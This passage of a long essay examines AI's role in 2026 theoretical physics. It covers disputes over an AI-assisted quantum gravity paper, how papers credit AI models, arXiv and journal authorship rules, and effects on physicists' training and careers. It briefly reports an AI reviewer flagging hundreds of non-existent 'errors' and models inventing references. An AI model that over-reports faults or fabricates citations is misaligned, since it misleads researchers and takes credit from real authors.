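This tally deserves less weight than his own arguments, because an AI referee asked to look for obstacles may be too ready to find them. In the same month, a widely shared post reported 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in astrophysics papers. According to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), many were the AI's own mistakes, and human experts spotted them quickly. In one case, Claude had marked a statement that simulations match observations as an error. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey judged the wording perhaps generous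 but backed by evidence.

Oppenheim has a stake in the matter too, because he works on a rival theory in which gravity is classical rather than quantum. In *Postquantum gravity* (Oppenheim, 2026), an October post about that theory's strengths and weaknesses, he complains that researchers rarely discuss the flaws of their own approaches in public, partly because funding is at stake. He had also already written a sceptical post about AI and physics. *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) discusses a paper whose main idea came from GPT-5 and which Brockman had also promoted. Oppenheim wrote that the answer to the paper's question had been known for 35 years and that the paper got it wrong. He may therefore be inclined to doubt a paper like Chandrasekaran's, but he points to particular steps that others can inspect.

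Geoff Penington of the University of California, Berkeley, a physicist with different interests whom Chandrasekaran thanks for comments or discussion, reached a similar view. According to 凤凰网, he could find nothing in the basic construction that would not apply equally to a non-renormalisable scalar field theory, a much simpler theory without gravity that has the same kind of incurable infinities. Physicists don't think such a theory exists at arbitrarily short distances, so if the construction would "work" for it too, it would prove something they think is false. This may be the most damaging objection, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of canonical quantisation. Chandrasekaran could answer that only gravity focuses light rays, but he seems to use focusing to limit the number of states, after he has set up the time evolution.

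*Quantum Gravity Solved?* (atdotde, 2026), based on a skim of the paper and a discussion with Claude, concludes that important issues remain before anyone can claim success. Chandrasekaran does not appear to have published a reply. On 6 December, *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance* (Campos Ortiz, 2026) still reported Oppenheim's view that the paper doesn't show these problems to be solved. Eleven days is a short time for 83 pages, and a later version could fill some of the gaps, but for now the paper is a proposal whose hardest steps are unproved.

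### A narrow question and a broad theory

Claude's result on the Hawking-Page transition and Chandrasekaran's paper appeared less than three weeks apart, and both involved long calculations with a leading AI model. Claude's result settles the sign of a number in a fixed theory, where a second calculation could show that the first was wrong. Chandrasekaran's paper proposes a theory, and physicists don't agree on which tests it has to pass. Oppenheim suggests a count of microstates, diffeomorphism invariance and a classical limit.

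Oppenheim's main objections concern what the paper assumes or leaves out, not GPT-6 Astra's calculations. AI is strongest when someone has already settled the starting assumptions and wrong answers can be detected, because it can then try many approaches and discard those that fail. When the assumptions themselves are in doubt, a model can produce correct algebra without making the conclusion any more reliable.

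It would be unfair to judge AI's limits from this. Very able people failed to make canonical quantisation work long before language models existed, and the choice of approach here may have been entirely human. According to a Brazilian press report that Claude cites in the atdotde post, Chandrasekaran says he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged the answers. If so, Oppenheim is mostly attacking the parts of the work that Chandrasekaran did himself.

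Penington's objection suggests a fairly well-defined problem that would be useful to give Claude. The task is to apply the same construction to a scalar field theory that physicists believe doesn't exist, and find the step that fails. If no step fails, the construction can't be evidence for quantum gravity, but if one does, physicists will know what property of gravity is needed at that step.

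## Credit, authorship and responsibility

If a physicist gives Claude that test and Claude finds the step that fails, somebody will have to decide whose names go on the paper. Readers use the names on a scientific paper to learn who had the idea, who did the work and who will answer for errors. Being named also helps a physicist's career, because hiring and promotion committees look at publications. With human authors, credit, responsibility and career rewards tend to go together. A doctoral student who spends a year on a calculation can explain it and correct any mistakes found in it, and will list it on job applications.

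An AI model can do the labour and have ideas, at least in the sense of proposing something its users had not thought of. Answering for errors is harder. It partly means explaining the work when someone questions it, which models can do well. GPT-6 Astra correctly defended its answers against the experts' own solutions in Raju's benchmark. But it also means having something to lose. An author who publishes careless work risks their reputation and perhaps their job, while Claude will answer its next user in the same way whatever happens to the paper. A model also has no career to advance, though the credit is worth a lot to the company that sells it.

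### In the acknowledgements

Most physicists don't list AI as an author, but thank or mention it at the end of the paper. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, according to Kagan-Kans. Juan Maldacena, who proposed the best-known example of holography in 1997, acknowledged help from OpenAI models on two papers this year. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI to search the literature and do some calculations. A colleague who searched the literature for him would also be thanked, but one who did his calculations might expect more than thanks.

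Acknowledgements in other recent papers cover very different amounts of AI help. In *Exact Infrared Triangle in Gravity with Long-Range Interactions* (2026), the physicists write that they used ChatGPT and Claude to verify several formulas, and that neither contributed any ideas, calculations, results or conclusions. *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* (2026), a string theory paper, says that the core proof strategy "came largely from ChatGPT 6.1 Sol Ultra", which also did all the computations leading to one of the equations. The human authors justified the many steps that ChatGPT had left unjustified. The same page thanks Maldacena, among others, for helpful discussions. Nobody would have thought a mention there was enough for a person who had come up with the proof strategy.

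*A local action for Kodaira–Spencer gravity* (2026) has a single author, who claims the main idea and writes that everything else relied heavily on AI, particularly Claude Opus 5.5. The author describes one section as essentially due to Claude. It interprets the theory through the "double copy", a way of building gravity from two copies of a theory like the one for gluons. Claude's first proposal for this interpretation was very complicated, and it took many rounds of revision to make it reasonably simple. The author then had GPT-6 check parts of the mathematics independently, and takes responsibility for the whole paper.

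Physicists asked GPT how it would like to be acknowledged in *Finite-bath projected ensembles in dual-unitary circuits* (2026), after comparing its role to that of an additional collaborator. GPT suggested "interactive research aid" and said it preferred something accurate and understated to being thanked like a human. The description is sensible, but GPT's answer is weak evidence that it wants anything, since a model's answers about itself depend heavily on how its company trained it.

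Questions of credit can arise before there is a paper. *Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026) deals with a conjecture that sets a minimum mass for a spacetime whose black holes have a given area. Humans derived the first version of the key identity in early February. In mid-February they brought in Claude to help with the messy algebra of the general version and to check every identity. They call its help "appreciated, but not decisive". They also tried using Claude to find a further argument that might have led to a full proof, but left these attempts out of the paper. Even if the attempts were correct, they write, "Claude would have been the lead author", and they did not want to publish ideas they had not polished for correctness and presentation. Quality was clearly part of the reason, but when people leave an argument unpublished because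 they don't feel it is theirs, others can't build on it.

Readers mostly have to take these statements on trust. A physicist who wants the credit has a reason to understate what the AI did, while one who gets free access from an AI company, which is common, may be tempted to overstate it. One of the physicists behind *Expiscating the black hole singularity in holography* (2026) had free use of OpenAI's models, and one behind *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* had free use of Google's. Both disclosed it. *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* also comes with a file of ChatGPT's original output, so anyone can compare the model's argument with the published one, which is far more useful than reading that the AI was "helpful" or "decisive".

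### Credit outside the acknowledgements

Chandrasekaran is the only author of his paper on quantum gravity. Its title page lists only his Stanford affiliation, although he also works at OpenAI. According to 凤凰网, he uses the acknowledgements to credit several of the derivations and proofs to months of work with GPT-6 Astra, which took 400 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). He thanks OpenAI's Sam Altman last.

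GPT-6 Astra's share of the credit grew as the news spread. In one passage, 凤凰网 credits Chandrasekaran and Astra jointly with the whole study's core derivations and proofs, but later in the same article with only "several" of them. Oppenheim introduced the work as "a paper by a Stanford physicist and GPT-6 Astra", which in effect makes the model a co-author. Oppenheim was about to criticise the paper, so the wording was unlikely to be a favour to OpenAI. But readers who never open the paper will judge who deserves credit from headlines and subtitles rather than the author line.

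The gluon paper that preceded OpenAI's work on gravitons lists Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, as a co-author, but not ChatGPT. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed the formula after the physicists got stuck. A second AI system, which they called Super Chat, proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analysing the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. Weil can answer a journal's letters, which ChatGPT can't be relied on to do, but an author list like this doesn't tell readers that a machine found the formula.

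### Papers that credit Claude with the main work

Claude did the main work on the preprint of 7 November and a physicist helped with the checking, which reverses the roles in the usual acknowledgement. EconoTimes does not report who signed the preprint.

Anthropic went further on 2 December with a mathematics paper signed by Claude. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, or rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator must keep some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point, within itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026), an internal Claude research model gets the credit, while Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved the presentation.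 On many human papers, that would be enough to make the researchers authors.

The signature matters less here than it would in physics, because the proof also exists in Lean. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three independent checking programs. It also confirmed that the formal statement correctly specifies a Hilbert space, which mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class. Anyone who distrusts Claude can therefore rely on the checkers. The calculation of b has no formal proof, so readers need a person who will take responsibility for it.

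In a similar story eleven days before the paper signed by Claude, Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a mathematician employed by Anthropic, with Claude as the tool that helped him. He may well have contributed more than the researchers did in December. But "a mathematician solved it with Claude" and "Claude solved it and mathematicians confirmed it" can describe much the same collaboration, so readers need to know who did what to choose between them.

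### What the rules say

Most physicists post their preprints on arXiv, an online archive. In January 2023, its leaders decided that a program such as ChatGPT could not be an author. According to UKSG (2023), an organisation for libraries and publishers, they reasoned that a program cannot take responsibility for a paper's contents or agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. Authors may use AI but must report any significant use.

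The rule dates from two months after ChatGPT came out, when the main worry was that it would write bad prose and crediting a chatbot for a proof was not yet an issue. It has lasted because neither of the reasons for it depends on how able the model is, and a model that can solve the invariant subspace problem still can't sign a contract.

In May 2026 arXiv set out penalties for submitting papers with unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's computer science section, said that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for everything in it, whether a person or a program produced it (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). If a paper has clear evidence that nobody checked the AI's output, its authors face a one-year ban, as Research Information also reported. Dietterich's examples of such evidence include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot phrases such as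 "Here is a 200-word summary". After the ban, their new papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them, according to The Decoder.

These penalties apply to carelessness that anyone can see. A physicist who trusted Claude's three-loop calculation and published the wrong sign would probably escape them, because a wrong sign looks the same as an honest mistake. Some researchers also worried about uneven enforcement and falsely listed co-authors. Someone could, for instance, get a rival banned by adding the rival's name to a sloppy paper.

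Journals have taken much the same line. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, announced a week before arXiv did that it would not accept a language model as an author and that researchers should document its use in the methods or acknowledgements. Smaller journals often follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the computer science journal Programming Journal, follows both the committee and the Association for Computing Machinery. It distinguishes between AI that creates content from a prompt and tools that only correct or translate what a person has written. In general, it allows AI to help with scholarly work but not to replace it.

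In its ethics guidelines, the American Physical Society, which publishes the *Physical Review* journals, limits authorship to those who made a significant contribution to the concept, design, execution or interpretation of a study. It also expects co-authors to share some responsibility for the paper. Claude easily meets the first condition for the Hawking-Page calculation, since it carried out almost all of it, but it can't meet the second. The guidelines also say that everyone who made a significant contribution should have the chance to be an author, but they are older than any of these chatbots, and that rule wasn't written with software in mind.

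### Whether a model should be an author

The first argument for listing a model as an author is honesty. If ChatGPT finds the strategy for a proof and two people fill in the steps, an author line with only human names gives a false impression of who had the idea. Most people who cite a paper never reach the acknowledgements, and databases index authors much more thoroughly than acknowledgements. This will make it hard to work out later how much physics AI had done by 2026.

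Journals also hold people to a looser standard of responsibility than the rules suggest. In 2015 *Physical Review Letters* published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass from the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. The paper had more than 5,000 authors, and no single author could vouch for every part of it. Journals also list authors who died before publication and so can't correct errors. If these people can be authors because they did some of the work, it seems arbitrary to exclude a model that did most of it.

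But each of the 5,000 had agreed to be an author, and the experiments have procedures for finding whoever made a mistake. When an author has died, the surviving ones answer for the paper. It's hard to see what the equivalent would be for Claude. A one-year ban on Claude would either do nothing or shut out every physicist who uses it. Claude also changes from version to version. *Expiscating the black hole singularity in holography* lists seven versions of models from two companies, and the November preprint doesn't give a version. If someone finds an error in five years, the model that made it may have been retired by its developer, and a newer one under the same name would have access to the calculation only through the paper.

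Listing Claude as an author would also advertise Anthropic. Claude helps so many people that it would soon have more publications than any physicist, and readers would learn almost nothing about a particular paper from seeing its name. Readers would also be at risk if human authors started to blame the model for errors, because those authors would have less reason to check its work. That risk is greatest in long calculations, where humans most need a reason to check because checking is so difficult.

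On balance, the case against listing the model as an author is stronger, but only because a short statement can disclose its role more clearly. The statement can record which ideas came from the model, what it calculated and what people had to repair, while the author line shows who is responsible. *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* already does this, and readers can check its statement against the original output. Such statements would be easier to find if databases indexed them alongside authors' names.

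This solution needs at least one human who understands the work well enough to sign. As AI does more of the work, there will be papers with no such person. The company could then sign as an organisation, as large experimental collaborations do. Anthropic can correct a paper and has a reputation to lose, so readers would have learned more about who answers for the December proof from its name than they do from Claude's.

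### The people who set the problem

Ofer Aharony, Joseph Marsano, Shiraz Minwalla, Kyriakos Papadodimas and Mark Van Raamsdonk wrote the 2003 paper that reduced the Hawking-Page question at weak coupling to the sign of one number. In the news coverage, Reed names Hawking and Page but calls these five "a group of physicists", and EconoTimes mentions only "a 2003 study". Neither article quotes a physicist on who deserves credit for the result.

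Posing the problem shouldn't make these five authors on the new paper. Scientists credit people who pose a problem by citing them, and Fermat isn't a co-author of Wiles's proof. If posing a problem were enough for authorship, it would be hard to know where to stop, because the 2003 paper built on Sundborg's calculation and on Witten's link between deconfinement and black holes, and Witten had built on Hawking and Page. The five also can't answer for a calculation they didn't do.

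But they did far more than Fermat, who left a statement and no usable method. They turned a vague question about black holes into a calculation, worked out what each answer would mean, and two years later used a simpler theory to show that it could be done. Before AI, whoever spent years finishing such a calculation had a good claim to most of the credit, because few people could or would do it. If a model can finish one for the price of a laptop, as Claude did with the nine-loop calculation, that labour is no longer scarce, and more of the credit ought to go to the people who made the problem solvable.

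Credit doesn't automatically reach everyone whose earlier work made a result possible. Von Hippel, who set the nine-loop challenge and told the story on Anthropic's site, became the person known for the problem, although the method came mostly from Lance Dixon and his collaborators over many years. Von Hippel says so himself, but "Claude beats a blogger's challenge" is an easier story to tell than the history of the bootstrap. Dumé's Physics World article on the jamming problem includes a photograph of the five physicists who wrote the original 2014 paper, but it credits the solution to two of them, Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, with help from Claude.

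Language models make credit even harder to assign because they learn from so many people's papers at once. In August, when Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the line predicted by the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had drawn on "extensive prior research by mathematicians over the past decades". Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but they usually remember roughly where they found a method and can cite it. A model may use a method without being able to identify who invented it, or may cite a paper that doesn't exist. Invented references are a sign of carelessness, and each one also takes a citation away from whoever did the work.

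Physicists have practical reasons to care about who gets credit. Setting a good problem takes time, and contributors to Raju's benchmark had to "sacrifice potential publication elsewhere" or do a small research project specially for the test. A physicist who has worked out how to attack a hard question, but not yet answered it, now has to consider that a company could use the published plan to finish the work within days and get the publicity. The safe choice is to keep the plan private until the calculation is done. If many people do that, there will be fewer published plans like the 2003 paper for AI to carry out.

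Companies could easily address this by naming the people who set the problem in the announcement and inviting them to check the answer before publication. For the Hawking-Page transition, that would mean asking the people who already did the three-loop calculation for gluons, since few physicists are better placed to notice a wrong sign.

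## How physicists' work and training are changing

Checking a machine's calculations and deciding what it should calculate next are becoming an ordinary part of a theorist's job. Kagan-Kans interviewed seven experts about this for his article of 17 November. They talked about AI in physics generally, and Schwartz, for one, gave his interview in October, before Claude's black-hole results came out.

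### Hundreds of agents for one professor

Andreas Karch, the Austin physicist who has Astra check his old papers, keeps AI agents working around the clock. "I always have it do something," he told Kagan-Kans. Matthew Schwartz stopped during his interview to count the sessions running on his computer and got to 20, according to 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the article. Each session had 10 to 20 agents working on a different problem, so he had 200 to 400 agents in all. By comparison, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-funded university theory group as having at most a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and several graduate students. When Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more tokens, he said he didn't know and would have to try, and the company gave him some for free.

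Juan Maldacena uses AI more conventionally, for literature searches and some calculations. He said more and more physicists find AI helpful with calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". AI can speed up less of the work of Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of that work is figuring out what to do, and he may have finished 95 per cent of it by the time he can start calculating, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026).

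Emre Onur Kahya, a physicist at Istanbul Technical University who is outside the group, wrote on X in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. 虎嗅网 reports that Claude also wrote a paper and the code, and found mistakes in his old work that didn't change the conclusion. Theses are usually public, so Claude may have been trained on his, though finding the mistakes suggests that it did more than copy. The 10 hours also exclude any time Kahya and his supervisor had spent choosing the calculation.

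Most scientists who use AI probably don't work like Schwartz. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in seven fields, including physics. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's requests. Everyone in the study had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they are probably keener on AI than most.

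### Which steps get faster

AI speeds up some stages of a theorist's research much more than others, so its effect depends on how much time the theorist spends on each.

Suppose one physicist spends 80 per cent of each project calculating. If calculation took no time, that physicist could finish five projects in the time one used to take. Harlow, with only 5 per cent of project time left to save, would get about 5 per cent more done. If each of them used to write one paper a year, they would now write about six between them, and five of those would come from the first physicist. Faster calculation therefore multiplies the papers that consist mostly of calculation. It also makes minor questions worth answering, because many people would spend an afternoon on a small correction in an obscure model, but few would spend a year on it.

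Several theorists described the uneven speed-up last summer in comments on *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University. Emil Martinec, a string theorist, found Claude "tremendously useful for numerics". He had avoided numerics because learning to do it well took too long. But he wrote that Claude had no physical intuition and needed a firm guiding hand. He also wrote that it made mistakes ten times faster than he could, which he meant partly as praise, because the speed let him try many more possibilities and drop the bad ones. Another commenter, Zohar, said it was better not to ask AI about conceptual difficulties at all, because it nearly always wasted a lot of his time.

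These comments predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the complaints may already be out of date, but the praise for AI as a way into unfamiliar subjects probably still holds. Chethan Krishnan wrote that he used to talk himself out of ideas that led too far from his expertise, and now does so less often.

Choosing the question is harder to speed up. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives the example of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons in a thin layer behave as if they carried fractions of an electron's charge. No computer could have followed so many strongly interacting electrons. In 1983 Robert Laughlin instead guessed a formula for their joint quantum state from its symmetry and its behaviour in certain limits. The guess was right and won him a Nobel Prize. Running more agents on the direct calculation wouldn't have helped, because it was the wrong calculation to attempt.

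But Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they have a specific question, they more often supply it themselves and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. A mathematician who used AI for suggestions described one drawback: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th." Physicists may also end up with similar ideas if thousands of them ask the same few models.

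One professor can't carefully check the output of 20 sessions a day. This is partly why Fleming and colleagues, a large group of particle theorists, want their field to organise itself more like experimental physics, where collaborations have around a thousand members. A bigger organisation could pay for the best models, build shared tests of which models to trust, and pool records of how agents fail. Theorists have long valued their independence, but those who simulate quarks on supercomputers formed a national organisation more than two decades ago, and its members still choose their own research.

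### More papers than anyone can read

The first alarm about a surge in theory papers came mostly from a counting error. In February, Woit (2026) reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* that submissions to hep-th, arXiv's section for high-energy physics theory, had nearly doubled. He found 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. But his search counted each paper on the date of its latest version. Revisions had since moved many 2024 papers to later months, while most of the newest papers were still counted in the month they were submitted.

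December's figure rose only 5 per cent, from 815 to 855, and January's rose 13 per cent, when counted by original date. Chang (2026) had Claude repeat the searches and suggested the same correction in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*.

By the summer, though, Woit did find an increase using the correct dates, with about a third more papers over three months than in earlier years and 49 per cent more in August than a year before. 凤凰网 reports that the number of papers rose by about 30 per cent for January to October as a whole, and that annual growth had never exceeded 8 per cent in the previous 20 years.

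AI is the most likely cause, because the number of physicists doesn't grow by a third in a year. The direct evidence is weaker, since Woit noticed few papers that openly relied on AI results. Submissions are also growing in other fields. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, a manuscript-handling system, received 33 per cent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The arXiv figures may also understate the growth in writing, because they leave out papers that arXiv hasn't posted. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv is rejecting a larger share of submissions and that the number it holds back for review is rising even faster.

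Physicists disagree about how good the new papers are. Schwartz thinks that many are badly written but that the science in them is probably sound. Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, skimmed the August papers and found them, if anything, less interesting than earlier ones. Both could be right, since a paper can be correct and still answer a minor question. Nobody can be sure, because nobody can read them all. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist in Austin, compared the supply of papers to an endless buffet, where even the finest food is no use once you can't digest any more.

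In a comment on *Looks Like it is Happening…*, the physicist Kevin Zhou wrote that senior colleagues once told him to check arXiv every day, but he now meets senior people who no longer read it at all. He expects physicists to rely more on private channels and conversations at the coffee machine. That would suit people in large departments, who already hear about good papers from colleagues, but students in small departments or in countries with few theorists depend much more on arXiv.

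Even private conversation has become riskier. Karch says that anyone you tell about an idea can immediately set agents to work on it, so physicists who think they have a big idea have to keep quiet. A young mathematician described a case in which a graduate student visited the lab, heard about some unfinished work, and later privately sent its head an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

### Learning by calculating

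Theorists used to make their names by finishing difficult calculations, and developed their judgment along the way. Karch told Kagan-Kans that if you do enough of these mechanical problems, you eventually understand the concepts behind them. He doesn't see how students could skip that step.

The pendulum is a small example of this. In school textbooks, its period depends on its length and on gravity, but not on how widely it swings. A student who derives the formula learns that this is an approximation, and that the first correction multiplies the period by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the widest angle from the vertical, in radians. At 20 degrees the correction is 0.8 per cent, which hardly matters. At 90 degrees it is 15 per cent, and the exact figure is 18 per cent. A student who has worked this out will be suspicious if a program uses the textbook formula for a wide swing, but someone who has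 only looked up the formula has no reason to be.

Schwartz needed this kind of suspicion when Claude took a formula from a different physical system, and he had it from decades of similar calculations. A student who supervises agents from the first year may never develop it, and so may accept errors that a supervisor is supposed to catch.

A research calculation used to train a student and also produce a paper, which helped to justify the student's salary. If Claude can produce the paper in 10 hours, students can still do the calculation to learn, as they do with textbook problems, but someone has to pay for a year of training for its own sake. One young mathematician worried about administrators choosing between $2,000 of tokens for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher. Another argued that supervisors should give students good small projects even if ChatGPT could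 do them. Their own first paper had come from tedious calculations that an older student needed done, and they had also gained a mentor.

The Hawking-Page calculation could have launched a career in this way, but a student who starts a similar calculation today risks having a company finish it first.

Data on theoretical physics students are lacking, but *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) covers about 226,000 people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States. Detection software found no AI writing in dissertations filed before 2023, but found it in 29 per cent of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry, than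 others from the same programme and year.

This doesn't show that AI made them worse scientists. A student who has already accepted a job at a bank has little reason to polish a thesis by hand. Writing is also a different skill from calculating, although Gross and colleagues argue that people often discover gaps in their reasoning when they have to write it down.

AI can also teach. A student stuck on a paper no longer has to wait for the next meeting with a supervisor, and the physicists on Woit's blog were enthusiastic about how quickly they could learn new subjects. But one anonymous commenter there warned that ChatGPT's explanations seemed shallow on subjects the commenter knew well and knowledgeable on those they didn't. Experienced physicists can notice this by asking about their own field, which beginners can't yet do.

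Raju has stopped taking doctoral students for now because he first wants to see what they would face. According to 凤凰网, some students have started writing problems for companies that sell training data to AI developers, at $80 to $100 an hour. Karch called the work nice extra money but not a career, and noted that it comes without health insurance.

### What young mathematicians say

The best evidence on how young researchers see their prospects comes from mathematics. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85 per cent of them graduate students and the rest postdoctoral researchers. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians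 rethink career* (2026), 76.3 per cent in the same survey expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

More than half of those who used AI for research said they didn't enjoy it, and more than three quarters of respondents felt less motivated because of it, according to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Among those with a subscription, 62 per cent paid for it themselves. About one respondent in six was spending $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan, a lot of money on a student's stipend. Several wrote that they felt they had to use AI to keep up with people who did.

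Brandenberger and colleagues say that their survey isn't rigorous. They sent a form to colleagues, who passed it on, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to fill it in. The 69.9 per cent also includes anyone whose chance of staying fell only from 90 to 85 per cent, and the researchers didn't ask why it fell. Careers can look worse for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists after the US government changed its science funding in early 2025, and found that the share who expected to stay in academia had dropped by 22 percentage points in six months. Still, AI is the likelier reason for a recent change of mind among the mathematicians, because those funding changes were more than a year old when they answered, and OpenAI had announced its Navier-Stokes solution only days before the survey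 opened.

Physics students may be less discouraged than mathematics students. AI companies have used famous mathematical problems to show off their models, and a mathematician can lose years of work when a model solves one first. The nearest equivalent in physics caused little distress. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that pure Yang-Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical theory in four dimensions. Karch wrote that this was tidying up for very mathematical people and that no physicist cared, since accelerator experiments had confirmed the theory decades ago. Most physicists also work with experiments or materials, where an answer depends on more than a proof.

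Students of quantum gravity resemble mathematicians much more closely. They have no experiments to fall back on, and they learn by doing long calculations of the kind that AI does well. They could even be worse off than mathematicians, who can at least make a career of explaining machine proofs that everybody knows are correct.

There seems to be no similar survey of young physicists. The American Institute of Physics has asked new graduates how they use AI at work, but not whether it has changed their plans. Physics Today's *Recent physics degree recipients use AI at work for coding, repetitive tasks* reports that graduates with doctorates were more likely than those with bachelor's degrees to use AI for hard equations and to develop machine-learning models. Some of them had jobs building AI, so better AI may improve their prospects.

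### A return to ideas

Kagan-Kans ends his introduction with the hopeful possibility that AI will let physicists calculate less and return, at least for a while, to older, more conceptual ways of working. In the mid-20th century, many physicists stopped asking what quantum mechanics meant because its equations worked so well, an attitude known as "shut up and calculate". Raju shares Kagan-Kans's hope, and said in a recent talk that AI might now give physicists time to stop and think. Harlow believes that the old way of doing physics is over, or soon will be, and isn't sad about it.

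Quantum gravity is a good field for this, because its hardest questions are conceptual. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, told a meeting covered by Physics World that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while physicists are at their best when they depart from the consensus. "Asking good questions is us," he said, disagreeing directly with Schwartz. Ginsberg's employer sells AI, so he had no commercial reason to understate its abilities.

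People who hope for a return to ideas often mention Einstein, who was better known for thought experiments than for calculation. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall wouldn't feel their own weight, which became the starting point for general relativity. He then needed eight years, a good deal of unfamiliar geometry and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to turn the idea into equations. AI might have saved him much of that time, but he might not have understood what the theory needed without his failed attempts.

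Georgescu (2026), in *The Invariants of Physics Research*, likewise includes deep craft among the things that still make someone a physicist, along with free play, social interaction and the search for questions. If she is right, physicists can't simply leave the craft to AI and concentrate on finding questions.

Academic careers also reward the wrong things, so this won't happen by itself. A commenter called Moshe on *HEP-TH and AI* saw a chance to raise the quality of research, not just the quantity, at least for people like himself who were "out of the rat race". But someone applying for a first job competes with people whose agents produce a paper a month. A student who spends two years thinking about what time means in quantum gravity may have nothing to show a hiring committee, as was already true before AI.

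It is also unclear how long ideas will remain a human speciality. Some physicists Aaronson knows think AI in physics is only six to twelve months behind AI in mathematics. Schwartz is sure that by next summer AI will do most of the creative steps by itself and write papers from start to finish, and he expects that a year later people won't understand what it is doing. He has more experience with these agents than almost anyone, but his forecast assumes AI will get much better at judging which questions matter, a task for which his own project still needed experts. Raju expects the present division of labour, in which AI calculates and people think, to last at least a few months, and doesn't know what comes next. A doctorate takes about five years, so even if this division lasts ten times as long as that, a student starting now can't count on it lasting until they graduate.

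Kagan-Kans also asked some of the physicists whether they would accept the end of human physics in exchange for a theory of quantum gravity. Schwartz said yes, joking about selling his soul to the devil. Harlow said no, and that he probably wouldn't even look at the answer and would go and find a bar where he could play the piano. Maldacena didn't think it mattered who created the knowledge, as long as people could still understand it. If Schwartz's forecast is right, they will no longer be able to by about 2028.

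## What would count as a revolution in science

Most people would call it a revolution if AI began doing physics that people couldn't follow. Some writers use "revolution" to mean that a field has replaced its basic concepts, some that it has gained a new instrument, and some that discoveries are coming much faster. Any of these can happen without the others, so the answer to Atlantico's question about Claude's November 2026 results depends on which sense of the word one uses.

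### Replacing the concepts

The best-known account is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists in a settled field share a paradigm, a set of concepts, model solutions and standards from which they learn what to ask and what a good answer looks like. Most of them do "normal science", applying the paradigm to new cases. Sometimes they get a result that doesn't fit, called an anomaly. If serious anomalies persist, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and eventually replace it with another, which Kuhn called a revolution.

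Special relativity is a good example. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, as sound travels through air. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how they split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths and recombined it, with the apparatus on a stone slab floating in mercury. They didn't find the tiny difference in travel time they expected. Hendrik Lorentz reconciled this result with the ether by proposing that objects shorten as they move through it. The Earth would have to shrink by only about 6 centimetres.

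Einstein dropped the ether in 1905 but kept much of the mathematics. If an event happens at time t and position x for someone at rest, a person moving at speed v gives it the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. As Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, points out, earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré had treated t′ as a fictitious time. Einstein said that it was simply time, so two people can disagree about whether two events are simultaneous without either being wrong. Someone who checked only the algebra could have missed the revolution entirely.

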